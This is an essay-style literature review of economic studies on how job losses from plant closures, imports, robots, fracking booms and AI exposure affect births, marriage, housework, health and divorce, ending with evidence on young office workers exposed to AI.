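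The studies also covered different women. The Finnish and Norwegian studies included only couples. Among Danish textile workers, the difference between women's and men's births was strongest for those who were single in 1999, but in the wider Danish sample, having a partner made no significant difference to how women responded.

### Whether there is a career to return to

When an Austrian firm with 50 employees closed, other firms still needed bookkeepers. The women who found new work earned almost as much as similar women who had kept their jobs. They had a career to rebuild, so delaying a baby could be worthwhile. In Denmark, imports eliminated many of the manufacturing jobs that a machine operator could have moved to. Keller and Utar's research summary, *A Biological Clock Explanation for the Gender Gap in Earnings*, describes a switch to the growing service sector as the only viable path.

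Some of the Danish differences between occupations fit this explanation. Births rose among machine operators, whose skills were of little use outside manufacturing, and fell among women in service jobs, who could more easily do similar work for another employer. But the result for machine operators is significant only at the 10% level, and births also rose among professionals, many of whom probably had skills that other employers wanted.

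None of these studies measured women's career expectations, so the explanation is an inference. It suggests that AI's effect on births will depend on what kind of work remains. If a 31-year-old claims handler loses her job but can retrain for a career with rising pay, the Austrian model predicts that she will wait to have a baby, because she is starting again at the bottom. If the only jobs left offer no progression, she has less reason to wait. A 39-year-old may have a baby first even if a good new career is available, because she cannot safely delay.

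A woman with no career to return to may still decide against a child because she doubts that she and her partner can support one. The Norwegian results suggest that her partner losing his job could also stop them from having a second. A monthly payment might help with these worries. It would do less for a woman who is waiting to re-establish herself at work, because a baby could still slow her progress in a new job.

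## Earning and housework after a job is lost

Most studies find that when one partner loses a job, the other earns very little extra, and the jobless partner takes on a modestly larger share of the housework.

### Wives' earnings after a husband's layoff

When a wife does more paid work after her husband loses his job, economists call it the added worker effect. In *Job Displacement, Family Dynamics, and Spousal Labor Supply* (2020), Halla, Schmieder and Weber looked for this effect among about 48,000 Austrian couples in which the husband had lost his job in a plant closure or mass layoff between 1990 and 2007. They compared these couples with similar ones whose employers had not closed or cut staff.

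Over the next five years, the husbands earned an average of €601 (24%) less a month. Their wives earned €11 a month more, which made up about 2% of the loss, or about 3% at the upper end of the margin of error. If Mark lost his $4,000 a month and Erin responded like an average Austrian wife, she would earn about $75 more.

Almost all the response came from wives who had not been working. The share of them with a job rose by 1.9 percentage points. Wives who already had jobs did not earn more, although many worked part time and could in principle have added hours.

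Halla and colleagues conclude that couples with very young children did not swap roles when the father lost his job, even though most of the mothers were on leave, many could return to their old jobs, and the father was now free to look after the child. In their main comparison, employment among mothers of children under three rose by 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.5 to +2.7. A small response is therefore possible, but the husbands' employment had fallen by about 17 points, so few couples swapped.

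Austria, where this test was run, is conservative about working mothers. In surveys, more than a third of Austrians strongly agreed that a pre-school child suffers if the mother works, compared with about 10% or fewer in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. Nurseries were also scarce, so a mother who took a job often had only the father to leave a baby with.

Swedish wives were much more likely to have jobs already, and they did not raise their earnings either. In *Income after job loss*, Eliason (2009) followed 1,122 couples in which the husband's workplace closed in 1987. From the fourth to the twelfth year after the closure, the husbands earned about 14,200 kronor a year (6%) less than they otherwise would have. Their wives earned about 3,000 kronor a year less, though this could be due to chance. At the top of the margin of error, the wives' added earnings would have replaced about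 11% of their husbands' loss.

Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2022) found in *In Sickness and in Health* that when men in Finland lost their jobs, their partners' earnings rose by at most 3% in the long run. The response was also very small when women lost their jobs.

American wives may do more to make up for a husband's job loss. Eliason cites research by Melvin Stephens in which wives' extra work eventually replaced over a quarter of their husbands' lost income. But Montgomery, in *Unemployment and Intra-household Time Allocation*, finds only a small response in American time diaries. Women with an unemployed spouse worked about 1.5 hours more a week, and men about one hour more.

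### What taxes and benefits replaced

Generous benefits seem a weak explanation for why European wives did so little extra paid work, because wives in Sweden did not earn more even when benefits covered little of their husbands' lost pay. Swedish unemployment insurance replaced almost 70% of the lost pay in the year of the closure, 30% in the next year and 11% two years after that. The share rose again to about a third in later years, when Sweden was in recession. These figures are somewhat too high, because some private top-up insurance appears in the Swedish records as earnings, which makes the lost pay look smaller than it was.

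For Austrian layoffs from 2001 onwards, Halla and colleagues followed the couple's income through the tax and benefit system.

| Measure of the couple's income | Average monthly loss over five years |
|---|---|
| Earnings before tax | €770 |
| Earnings after tax and social security contributions | €474 |
| The same, plus unemployment benefits | €430 |

Lower taxes and contributions offset 38% of the loss and benefits another 6%, so the couple bore 56%. Benefits look small because they mainly covered the first months. Regular unemployment benefit lasted 20 to 39 weeks, and the means-tested payment that followed shrank by a euro for every euro of other family income, which gave a wife little reason to take a job while her husband received it. An unconditional payment would not have this drawback, though it might reduce work in other ways.

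### Where the lost working hours go

Americans worked about two hours a week less in 2009 and 2010 than they had just before the recession. A simple comparison of the two periods suggests that almost 80% of that time went to leisure and practically none to housework, but it mixes the recession's effects with an older trend. Housework had already been declining for decades, and leisure had been growing.

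In *Time Use during the Great Recession*, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) compared states where working hours fell a lot with states where they fell little. About 30% of the lost hours went to unpaid work at home, including shopping and repairs, and about 50% to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Job search took 2% to 6%.

An earlier version, *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), gives separate estimates for men and women. Cooking, cleaning and laundry took up 12.8% of women's lost work hours and 7.1% of men's. At those rates, a woman who lost a 40-hour job would spend about five more hours a week on these chores, and a man about three more. This conversion is rough because the estimates describe whole states, including people who kept their jobs but worked shorter hours. The difference between men and women is also significant only at the 10% level. Sleep took up more of the lost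 hours than these chores did, at 24% for women and 12% for men.

### Unemployed husbands and unemployed wives

The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, collected housework reports from 10,390 couples between 1979 and 2007. Comparing the same couple in years with and without a job loss rules out the effect of differences between couples that stay the same over time, such as how much a husband dislikes cooking. The European figures, from the British Sociological Association's *Women do more housework than men even when their partners are unemployed*, compare different households instead.

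| Place and unemployed partner | Change in his weekly housework | Change in her weekly housework |
|---|---|---|
| United States, husband | +3.2 hours | −1.3 hours |
| United States, wife | −1.6 hours | +6.4 hours |
| Europe, husband | +3.3 hours | Over +1 hour |
| Europe, wife | – | +4.4 hours |

Unemployed husbands did more housework, but still less than their wives. In the later years of the American survey, husbands averaged 7 hours of housework a week and wives 19. Adding the changes in the table to these averages gives about 10 hours for an unemployed husband and about 18 for his wife, even though many of these wives had jobs.

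The two sources differ on how a husband's unemployment affects his wife's housework. The American figure is a more reliable estimate of the effect, because couples with an unemployed husband may have divided the work differently even before he lost his job. But a family with less money may also cook more instead of eating out, which would add to both partners' housework.

A jobless husband may spend some of his three extra hours of housework doing the same chores more slowly. *Unemployment and the Division of Housework in Europe* notes that people with time to spare may feel less pressure to finish a task quickly.

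*Unemployment and Housework in Couples*, which followed 12,183 German couples between 1991 and 2015, found that housework changed more when the husband was unemployed than when the wife was. This may be because many German wives worked part time and so gained less free time from losing a job, but this is a guess. The German finding doesn't support the claim that women always take on more of the housework after a layoff, although the American and European figures are consistent with it.

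### Marienthal, a village without work

Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in 1929 and 1930, leaving about three quarters of the families with nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, and Jahoda's later ideas about what people lose along with a job came partly from what they saw.

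Researchers asked villagers to write down how they had spent a day. Many men could name little beyond getting up, eating and going to bed. They sat at home, walked about or played cards, and helped only occasionally with chores such as fetching wood. When the researchers watched people walk along the main street, about two thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with one in ten of the women. The men also read less, despite their unlimited free time. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging readers.

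The women's days stayed full. Many had worked in the factory and done the housework in the evenings. Now they cooked, cleaned and mended clothes on much less money. The researchers described them as unpaid but not really unemployed. Even so, many said they would go back to the factory if they could, and not only for the wages.

Families received unemployment benefit for some months, then a lower emergency payment, and then nothing. The researchers sorted 100 families by how they were coping and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size. Families that still made plans had about 34 schillings per adult, resigned families 30, families in despair 25, and families that had given up on the household and children 19. The researchers expected more families to fall into the lower groups as their payments ran out. Couples who had got on well began to have small quarrels, and conflict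 worsened in marriages that were already troubled.

The Marienthal study had no comparison village and no record of how people spent their days before the closure. The village lost its wages and its work at the same time, so the researchers could not tell which loss did the harm. Despair could also be partly a cause of low income, since a family that has given up may manage its money worse or miss chances to earn a little. The study does show that free time alone need not lead men to take over the housework, even when almost every neighbour is jobless too and unemployment is not evidence of a particular man's character.

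### Couples in which the wife earns more

The breadwinner norm may well explain how Marienthal's men behaved, but it is hard to measure. Marianne Bertrand, Emir Kamenica and Jessica Pan published the best-known evidence for it in 2015. They sorted American couples by the wife's share of their joint earnings and found that the number of couples dropped by about 12% just past the point where her share reached half. They argued that people avoid marriages in which the wife earns more, or that wives limit their earnings to avoid earning more than their husbands.

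They also found that wives who could probably out-earn their husbands were less likely to work. Wives who did earn more spent longer on housework, the opposite of what you would expect from their bargaining power or free time. Their marriages were also less happy and more likely to end.

Later research has mostly explained away the sudden drop at one half. A small group of couples earn exactly the same amount, and the size of the drop depends heavily on which side they are counted. Suppose that 100 couples fall just below the halfway point, 100 fall just above it and 12 are exactly on it. Counting the 12 with the lower group produces an 11% drop, from 112 to 100, even though no couple is avoiding the upper group.

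Ariel Binder and David Lam showed that a cluster of this kind produces the drop in American census data. They also showed that few wives would earn more than their husbands even if nobody minded, because men earn more on average and high earners tend to marry each other. In Finland, Natalia Zinovyeva and Maryna Tverdostup traced the drop to spouses who work together, often in a family business, and whose earnings converge. The wives' relative earnings rose as this happened, whereas a norm against wives earning more would be expected to hold them down.

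These criticisms undermine the evidence for the drop but don't affect the findings on housework and marital happiness. Those findings are weaker evidence of cause and effect, since a wife may out-earn her husband because he is ill or has just lost his job, and either could strain a marriage and add to her work.

A comparison within Germany provides stronger evidence for the norm. Quentin Lippmann, Alexandre Georgieff and Claudia Senik found in 2020 that West German wives who earned more than their husbands did more housework and faced a higher risk of divorce, while East German wives did not. They attribute the difference to the communist state, which expected women to work full time. Women's employment already differed between East and West before the country's division, so communism may not explain all of the difference. Either way, the result suggests that the norm exists in some places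 and is weak in others.

American housework data fit the norm less well. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, unemployed husbands added 3.9 hours of housework a week if their wives had been working full time and 2.2 hours if their wives were homemakers. If jobless husbands avoided chores to protect their sense of being men, they should avoid them most when their wives are earning. Couples seem to respond to who has time, though not very much.

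### Lasting harm to health after men's job losses

Gathmann and colleagues studied men who lost their jobs in plant closures during Finland's depression of the early 1990s. For every 10,000 displaced men, there were 110 extra deaths among the men and their partners over twenty years, or about one for every 90 couples. Only 24 of the 110 came within the first five years. The published version of the study (Gathmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the same overall rate.

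Men who lost their jobs died more often of heart disease, suicide and alcohol-related causes, and were more likely to need hospital treatment for mental illness. Women's job losses did not raise deaths, even in couples where both partners had worked or among women with careers similar to men's. Huttunen and Kellokumpu found that women's job losses in the same depression did affect births.

Gathmann and colleagues found that men's health suffered about as much whether or not they had been the main earner, and if anything slightly less in traditional couples. This makes the difference between the sexes less clear evidence for the breadwinner norm than it first appears, because the harm does not seem to come from a man falling behind his wife. It fits better with a broader expectation that a man should have a job, which would affect high and low earners alike.

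Among partners, by contrast, deaths rose somewhat more in traditional couples and did not rise in couples with dependent children at home. There was little sign that the partners died because they had been widowed.

Couples lost more income when the man's workplace closed than when the woman's did, and this loss accounts for up to a quarter of the extra deaths among men. If that estimate is right, a payment that replaced the lost income would not prevent most of the harm to men's health.

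## Places where men's work declined or boomed

Studies of layoffs compare people who lost a job with similar people who kept theirs, so they miss any harm that affects both groups. When a town's main industry shrinks, a man who still has his job may expect to lose it within a few years, so his girlfriend may put off marrying him.

The effects can also spread to people in other lines of work, because people in the same area have overlapping pools of potential partners. O'Grady's *With fewer men going to college, U.S. marriage market makes surprising shift* reports that American women with degrees have kept marrying at a stable rate even though fewer men now finish college. These women have increasingly married the higher-earning men without degrees. Michigan Public (2026) reports that women without degrees therefore have fewer economically stable men to marry, and that their marriage rate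 has fallen sharply.

### Comparing areas by their earlier industries

To measure such effects, researchers compare areas by the industries they had before the change began. In two hypothetical towns, 20% of workers are in manufacturing. In the first, 15% make furniture and 5% process food, while in the second the shares are reversed. Imports' share of the national market then rises by 20 percentage points for furniture and 1 point for food. Each town's exposure is the sum of these rises, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs.

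Furniture town: 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.05

Food town: 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.15

If marriage then falls further in the furniture town, researchers attribute the difference to imports. This assumes the two towns would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

In *When Work Disappears* (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson used this method to study Chinese imports in 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2014. Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product, which need not harm American factories, so they used only the part of the growth that matched China's exports to eight other rich countries. They also used the share of men in each local industry to divide an area's exposure between men's and women's jobs.

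### Opposite effects from the loss of men's and women's jobs

The average area's exposure rose by about one percentage point per decade. A rise of that size cut employment by 1.5 points among men aged 18 to 39 and by 0.9 points among women. Men's earnings also fell more than women's.

The table shows the effects of a one-point rise, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show what would happen if the whole rise fell on men's jobs or on women's jobs. About 60% of the actual rise fell on men's jobs.

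| Outcome, with its 1990 level | All jobs | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married (53%) | −1.0 points (−1.5 to −0.4) | −3.6 (−4.8 to −2.4) | +2.0 (+1.0 to +3.1) |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 (87) | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.8) | −4.7 (−6.3 to −3.0) | +2.0 (+0.3 to +3.7) |
| Mothers who are unmarried (24%) | +0.5 points (−0.1 to +1.1) | +3.3 (+1.8 to +4.7) | −2.6 (−4.3 to −1.0) |
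| Children living with a single parent and no partner (17%) | +0.3 points (+0.1 to +0.5) | +1.4 (+0.8 to +2.1) | −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.2) |
| Children in poverty (18%) | +0.6 points (+0.1 to +1.1) | +2.1 (+0.8 to +3.5) | −1.1 (−2.7 to +0.5) |

When men's jobs disappeared, motherhood declined less than marriage did, so a larger share of mothers were unmarried. The share of young women living with an unmarried partner did not rise, so cohabitation did not replace marriage.

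Becker's theory of specialisation predicts these opposite effects. If Mark's pay falls from $4,000 a month to $3,000 while Erin still earns $2,000, the gap between their wages halves and they gain less from being married. If her pay falls to $1,000 instead, the gap widens and they gain more. Erin would also find it harder to live alone, so the independence effect works in the same direction.

Drawing on his studies of poor Black neighbourhoods in American cities, the sociologist William Julius Wilson argued instead that women marry less when few men have secure work, whatever the women themselves earn. Autor and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations, because men's earnings fell both in absolute terms and relative to women's. But marriage rose where women's jobs disappeared, which should not have happened if only men's own economic position mattered, so relative earnings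 probably matter too.

Other changes besides lower pay could also have put women off marrying. Young men who lost work mostly ended up neither working nor studying, while young women mostly went back to education. A one-point rise in imports also increased deaths among young men by about 64 per 100,000 more than among young women over a decade, mainly from drugs and alcohol, HIV and homicide. Government payments would replace lost pay but would not by themselves cure addiction.

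Births rose in American areas where women's jobs disappeared, whereas the closure studies from Finland, Austria and Norway found that women who lost jobs had fewer children. One possible reason is that the American estimates cover every young woman in an area, including those who had never worked in a factory but married sooner. American factory workers may also have had more in common with the Danish women who lost jobs to imports than with the white-collar Austrian women, who had careers to rebuild.

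### Industrial robots in American regions

*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021) applied the same method to industrial robots in 741 American labour markets from 2005 to 2016. It used robot adoption in nine European countries to separate the effect of better technology from that of local economic conditions.

An extra 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers lowered men's incomes by 5.8% and women's by 1.6%, although the fall for women was not statistically significant. An increase of 1.9 is large, since the national figure rose only from 1.3 to 2.4 over the whole period. The table shows the effects of that increase on people aged 16 to 50. The intervals are rough because the published figures are rounded.

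| Outcome | Average | Effect of 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | −0.4 points | −1.2 to +0.4 |
| Divorced | 9.8% | +0.9 points | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | +0.4 points | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Women who had a baby in the past year | 5.9% | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 |
| Women who had a baby and were married | 3.3% | −0.4 points | −0.6 to −0.2 |
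| Women who had a baby and were unmarried | 1.9% | +0.3 points | +0.1 to +0.5 |

Births to married women fell by 12% and births to unmarried women rose by 15%. Most of the additional births outside marriage were to women who didn't live with a partner, so the increase in cohabitation doesn't explain them.

The divorce result is less clear than it looks because the survey recorded how many people were currently divorced, a number that would also rise if divorced people took longer to remarry.

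Employment rose in the areas with more robots, perhaps because higher productivity created service jobs. So the families in this study were responding to worse pay for men rather than a general shortage of work. AI could therefore affect marriages by lowering pay in an occupation, even without causing mass unemployment.

Robots and imports may also have changed how couples divide their time. In a doctoral thesis, Claudio Costanzo (2026) matched American time diaries with local exposure to both. Women spent more time on childcare and leisure and men worked longer hours, even though women's wages often rose relative to men's, which should have encouraged wives to do more paid work. Costanzo attributes this to a breadwinner norm that matters most when spouses earn nearly the same. That explanation comes from fitting a model to the diaries, so it is less certain than the change in time use.

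### Education and country in the European results

In *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) followed workers from 1994 to 2017 and measured how fast robots spread in each person's industry. On average, robots made little difference to marriages, births or divorces, but the effects differed by education.

The table shows how a large increase in robots (one standard deviation) changed the chance of each event. The last two rows cover jobless people who last worked in an industry that used robots.

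| Group | First birth | First marriage | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed men with basic education | −6% | −2% | +6% |
| Employed men with a degree | +5% | +3% | −12% |
| Employed women with basic education | +1% | +2% | +5% |
| Employed women with a degree | +3% | +3% | −14% |
| Men no longer in work | −9% | −6% | +5% |
| Women no longer in work | −10% | −1% | +2% |

Matysiak and colleagues attribute the pattern to robots replacing routine work while increasing demand for people who program machines, analyse data or supervise. They repeated the analysis using robot adoption in Finland, to reduce the influence of events specific to Sweden. The gap in divorce between workers with basic education and those with degrees remained large and precisely estimated. The margins of error for the differences in first births among employed people included zero. For men no longer in work, the falls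 grew to 17% for first births and 13% for marriages. Some of these men may have left work because of poor health, which could also have kept them from marrying.

Because the study compares workers in different industries, it would miss any town-wide change in the marriage market. This may be one reason the Swedish effects look smaller than the American ones. Matysiak and colleagues suggest they are also smaller because Sweden's benefits and job protection cushion displaced workers. They conclude that robots contributed little to the fall in Swedish fertility, from 1.98 children per woman in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

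Regional studies elsewhere in Europe also find that the effects vary by skill level. Summarising their own earlier work, Matysiak and colleagues report that robots reduced births in industrial, low-skilled or technologically lagging regions and increased them in prosperous, highly skilled ones. Costanzo found that in regions with many robots, women with low or high education had their first child earlier, while women in mid-skill occupations had theirs later. The average age at first birth barely changed.

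Costanzo explains the delay with a model in which having a child is irreversible and the resulting loss of earnings is uncertain, so a woman whose job prospects are changing can gain by waiting to see how they turn out. In his simulations, robots change when women have children and how many stay childless, but need not reduce the total number of children. His finding that low-skilled women have their first child sooner is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of fewer births in low-skilled regions, because sooner first births would normally raise the birth rate for a few years.

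### Higher pay without more marriages

If falling pay for men reduced marriage, higher pay might restore it. Kearney and Wilson (2017), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, tested this using the American fracking boom. In the mid-2000s, new drilling methods made it profitable to extract oil and gas from shale, a rock that happened to lie under some communities and not others. The researchers predicted each area's production from its geology and compared 2,044 areas between 1997 and 2012.

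For every $1,000 of new oil and gas per resident, average pay rose by 4.4% for men without degrees and by 2.3% for women without degrees. Births rose by 6 a year per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, from an average of 101, with 3.6 of the extra births to married women and 2.4 to unmarried women. But the share of women who were married did not clearly change (the estimate was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −3.0 to +0.3). Even the areas with the most drilling produced only $500 to $600 per resident in the peak years, so births there rose by about 3%.

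A rough comparison with the study of Chinese imports suggests that the fracking boom was large enough to have a detectable effect on marriage. In the imports study, the pay gap between the median man and the median woman shrank by about 2% of men's pay, and marriage fell by one percentage point. In the fracking study, $1,000 of production widened the gap among people without degrees by nearly 3% of men's pay. If raising men's relative pay had an equal and opposite effect to lowering it, marriage should have risen by a point or more, but the data make a rise that large very unlikely. The two studies measured pay differently, though, and imports harmed young men in ways that had little to do with pay.

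An earlier boom did lead to more marriages. When energy prices rose in the 1970s, earnings grew in the coal-mining areas of Appalachia, in the eastern United States. Kearney and Wilson compare the effects of a 10% rise in local earnings in the two periods.

| Outcome | Coal, 1969–1987 | Fracking, 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Births to married women | +7.5% | +12.4% |
| Births to unmarried women | −25.5% | +12.4% |
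| Women who have never married | −9.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |

Unmarried mothers accounted for 14% of births in the coal areas and 38% in the fracking study. Kearney and Wilson suggest that couples who wanted a child in the 1970s felt they had to marry first, while couples in the 2000s did not. Their other possible explanations are that fracking raised women's pay as well as men's, brought royalties to landowners, and created jobs that were hard on the men who did them. Couples may also have doubted that the work would last, which would matter if people wait to marry until a man's long-term prospects are clear.

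Kearney later wrote, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Would higher male earnings drive a marriage boom?* (2023), that the results cast doubt on the idea that improving men's economic position will necessarily increase marriage. The earlier loss of men's work could still have done harm by helping to make unmarried parenthood common. Unmarried parenthood could then have stayed common after pay recovered.

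The drilling boom raised the pay of men without degrees by only about 2% in the most heavily drilled areas. Lottery wins led to more marriages, at least for a time, but the prizes with clear effects were far larger than these pay rises.

A universal cash payment would resemble a return of men's factory jobs even less than the fracking boom did. It might help couples afford a wedding or a home, but it would not change the gap between their earnings, and it would make it easier for a wife to live alone.

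### Migration and long-run trends

People move in response to booms and closures, so an area's marriage rate can change even if nobody there behaves differently. Fracking increased the population of North Dakota's drilling counties by 12% to 25%, so Kearney and Wilson left out that state and Montana. In the other fracking states, migration added less than 1% to the population. Anelli and colleagues found similar results when they counted only people who had not moved in the past year, or only those living in the state where they were born.

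Migration is a bigger concern in the study of Chinese imports. A one-point rise in imports lowered men's share of the young adult population by a quarter of a percentage point, and deaths explain only about 14% of that. The rest of the missing men may have moved away, become homeless or gone to prison. A shortage of men does reduce marriages in a town, but men who left may have married elsewhere, so the national fall in marriages may be smaller than the local one.

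Marriage was also declining long before these shocks. The share of American adults who were married fell from 72% in 1960 to half in 2014 (CNN, 2017). Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports account for about a seventh of the fall in marriage among young women between 1990 and 2014 (2.4 of 16.7 percentage points).

If marriage was already declining faster in factory towns, a regional study could mistake that trend for an effect of job losses. Anelli and colleagues checked this for the 1980s and found that marriage, divorce and births to married women had not been moving differently in the areas where robots later spread. The fracking results are more sensitive to assumptions about local trends. When Kearney and Wilson allowed each area its own trend, the rise in births to unmarried women disappeared and the rise among married women became much smaller. They prefer the version without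 these trends, which can absorb part of the real response. Marriage did not increase in either version.

The decline in marriage may have reduced men's work. Moscoso Boedo studies the fall in employment and job-seeking among young American men without degrees, and separates the part due to men with the same partnership status working less from the part due to changes in how many had partners. He argues that some of the fall began with the decline in marriage. This could explain some of the national trend, but it explains the regional results less convincingly, because they rely on growth in Chinese exports to Europe and Japan, which a fall in American marriages would not cause.

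### From factory towns to offices

The regional studies mostly describe places where men without degrees lost well-paid manual work. Women hold many of the office jobs exposed to AI, so marriage may not decline as it did where men lost factory jobs. Marriages increased where women's factory jobs disappeared, but it would be risky to assume that this will happen again. If a couple needs two salaries to pay the mortgage, a fall in the wife's pay may make marriage less affordable rather than more attractive.

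The good results for Swedish graduates may not carry over to AI either. Robots made their skills more valuable, whereas AI can take over some of their analysis and writing. Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to delay family formation further, because early evidence suggests it reduces job openings for young graduates.

In the most direct test so far, Costanzo compared American labour markets by their exposure to AI. He found that marriage rates rose in the more exposed areas, while the number of divorces per marriage fell. He suggests that people value marriage more as insurance when skilled jobs become less secure.

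Suppose each worker has a 10% chance of losing their job in a given year. A single person has a 10% chance of having no earnings, while a couple whose risks are unrelated have a 1% chance. But two translators married to each other might lose their work at the same time, and in the worst case their chance of having no earnings would also be 10%.

The divorce result also needs careful interpretation, because the ratio of divorces to marriages falls when marriages rise, even if just as many couples divorce. For example, if an area still has 40 divorces but goes from 100 weddings to 110, the ratio drops from 40% to 36%. People may also have been marrying in response to the risk of losing their jobs, while most of them were still employed.

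## Office workers exposed to AI, and how well the studies fit them

By late 2026 the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarised in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations think the gap arose because employers hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off. They also accept that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

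That is a problem for using the layoff studies to predict what AI will do to families, because those studies follow people who had a job and lost it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations. It rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. The shortfall in exposed jobs, compared with a path that kept pace, is therefore

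1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks. A year earlier, the same measure was 15%.

The 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these young people have no work. Someone who fails to get a customer service job and takes a warehouse job instead lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones, so the switch counts twice. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Total employment at the firms grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

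The unemployment figures are even less alarming. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the rise in unemployment since 2022 at 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. Unemployment among new graduates rose more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that exposed workers had become less likely to find a job but hardly more likely to lose one. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 points.

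### Whether AI caused the decline

The timing suggests that AI did not cause all of the deterioration in exposed jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used American unemployment insurance records and found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering these occupations at lower rates. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed material found first jobs faster and at higher pay, which would be unlikely if AI had made their skills worthless.

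Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to official pay records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and recorded hours as similar workers who did not, and the data rule out average effects above 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall.

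The Danish data stop in December 2024, after which AI systems improved greatly and the American gap kept widening. A comparison between firms would also miss some effects. For example, an accounting firm that expects to need fewer trainees in two years may stop hiring them before its staff use AI at all.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the timing objection by saying that exposed occupations had only returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and fell below it afterwards. But their estimates shrink when they adjust for education, and they call the results descriptive, not causal. SIEPR notes that with extra controls, the decline among young workers is not noticeable until 2024. Interest rates and the end of over-hiring probably explain much of the early decline, and AI probably explains a growing part of the later one.

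### Clerical workers with little to fall back on

Layoffs may still come, and they would hurt some workers much more than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on how well workers could adapt to losing their jobs, based on their savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer, and how many jobs are nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter.

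Women make up 86% of those 6.1 million, according to the companion report, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The largest occupations are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (965,000). These figures describe who would struggle after losing a job, but they do not predict that anyone will lose one. The scores leave out the loss of status and purpose, which the layoff studies suggest matters to families.

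### What anyone has measured about AI and families

Claudio Costanzo's comparison of American labour markets found that marriage rose where AI exposure was higher. It appears to be the only study so far to link AI exposure to marriage, and no published study appears to link AI exposure to births. The Swedish research by Matysiak and colleagues is about industrial robots.

The closest evidence on home life is about time use. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) linked American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to each occupation's exposure to AI, and found that workdays grew longer and leisure shrank for people in more exposed occupations. The Danish records show no change in hours, though they may miss unpaid work in the evening. If the American result is right, AI may take time away from families even when nobody loses a job.

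Everything else has to come from older cases, and how well they fit depends on five differences.

### Who loses the work

Most of the research on divorce is about husbands who lost industrial jobs, but AI would affect women and graduates more heavily. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a model based on nearly two centuries of patents and occupations. The model projects that relative demand for white-collar work, educated workers and jobs that employ many women will fall over the next five to ten years, whereas earlier technologies mostly raised it.

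After late 2022, employment of women aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 4.5% a year and men's fell by 2.5%, according to GPA's *New payroll data shows Gen Z women losing job market ground*. The gap between the sexes was nearly as large in the least exposed occupations, so AI may not be why young women are faring worse than young men.

Austria's white-collar women are the best match for these office workers in the research on births. They had fewer children after their firms closed, while blue-collar women did not. But none of them was over 35, and many workers in the occupations that Manning and Aguirre worry about are 55 or older, which is partly why those occupations score badly. Applying the Austrian estimate to all clerks would exaggerate the fall in births, since many clerks have finished having children.

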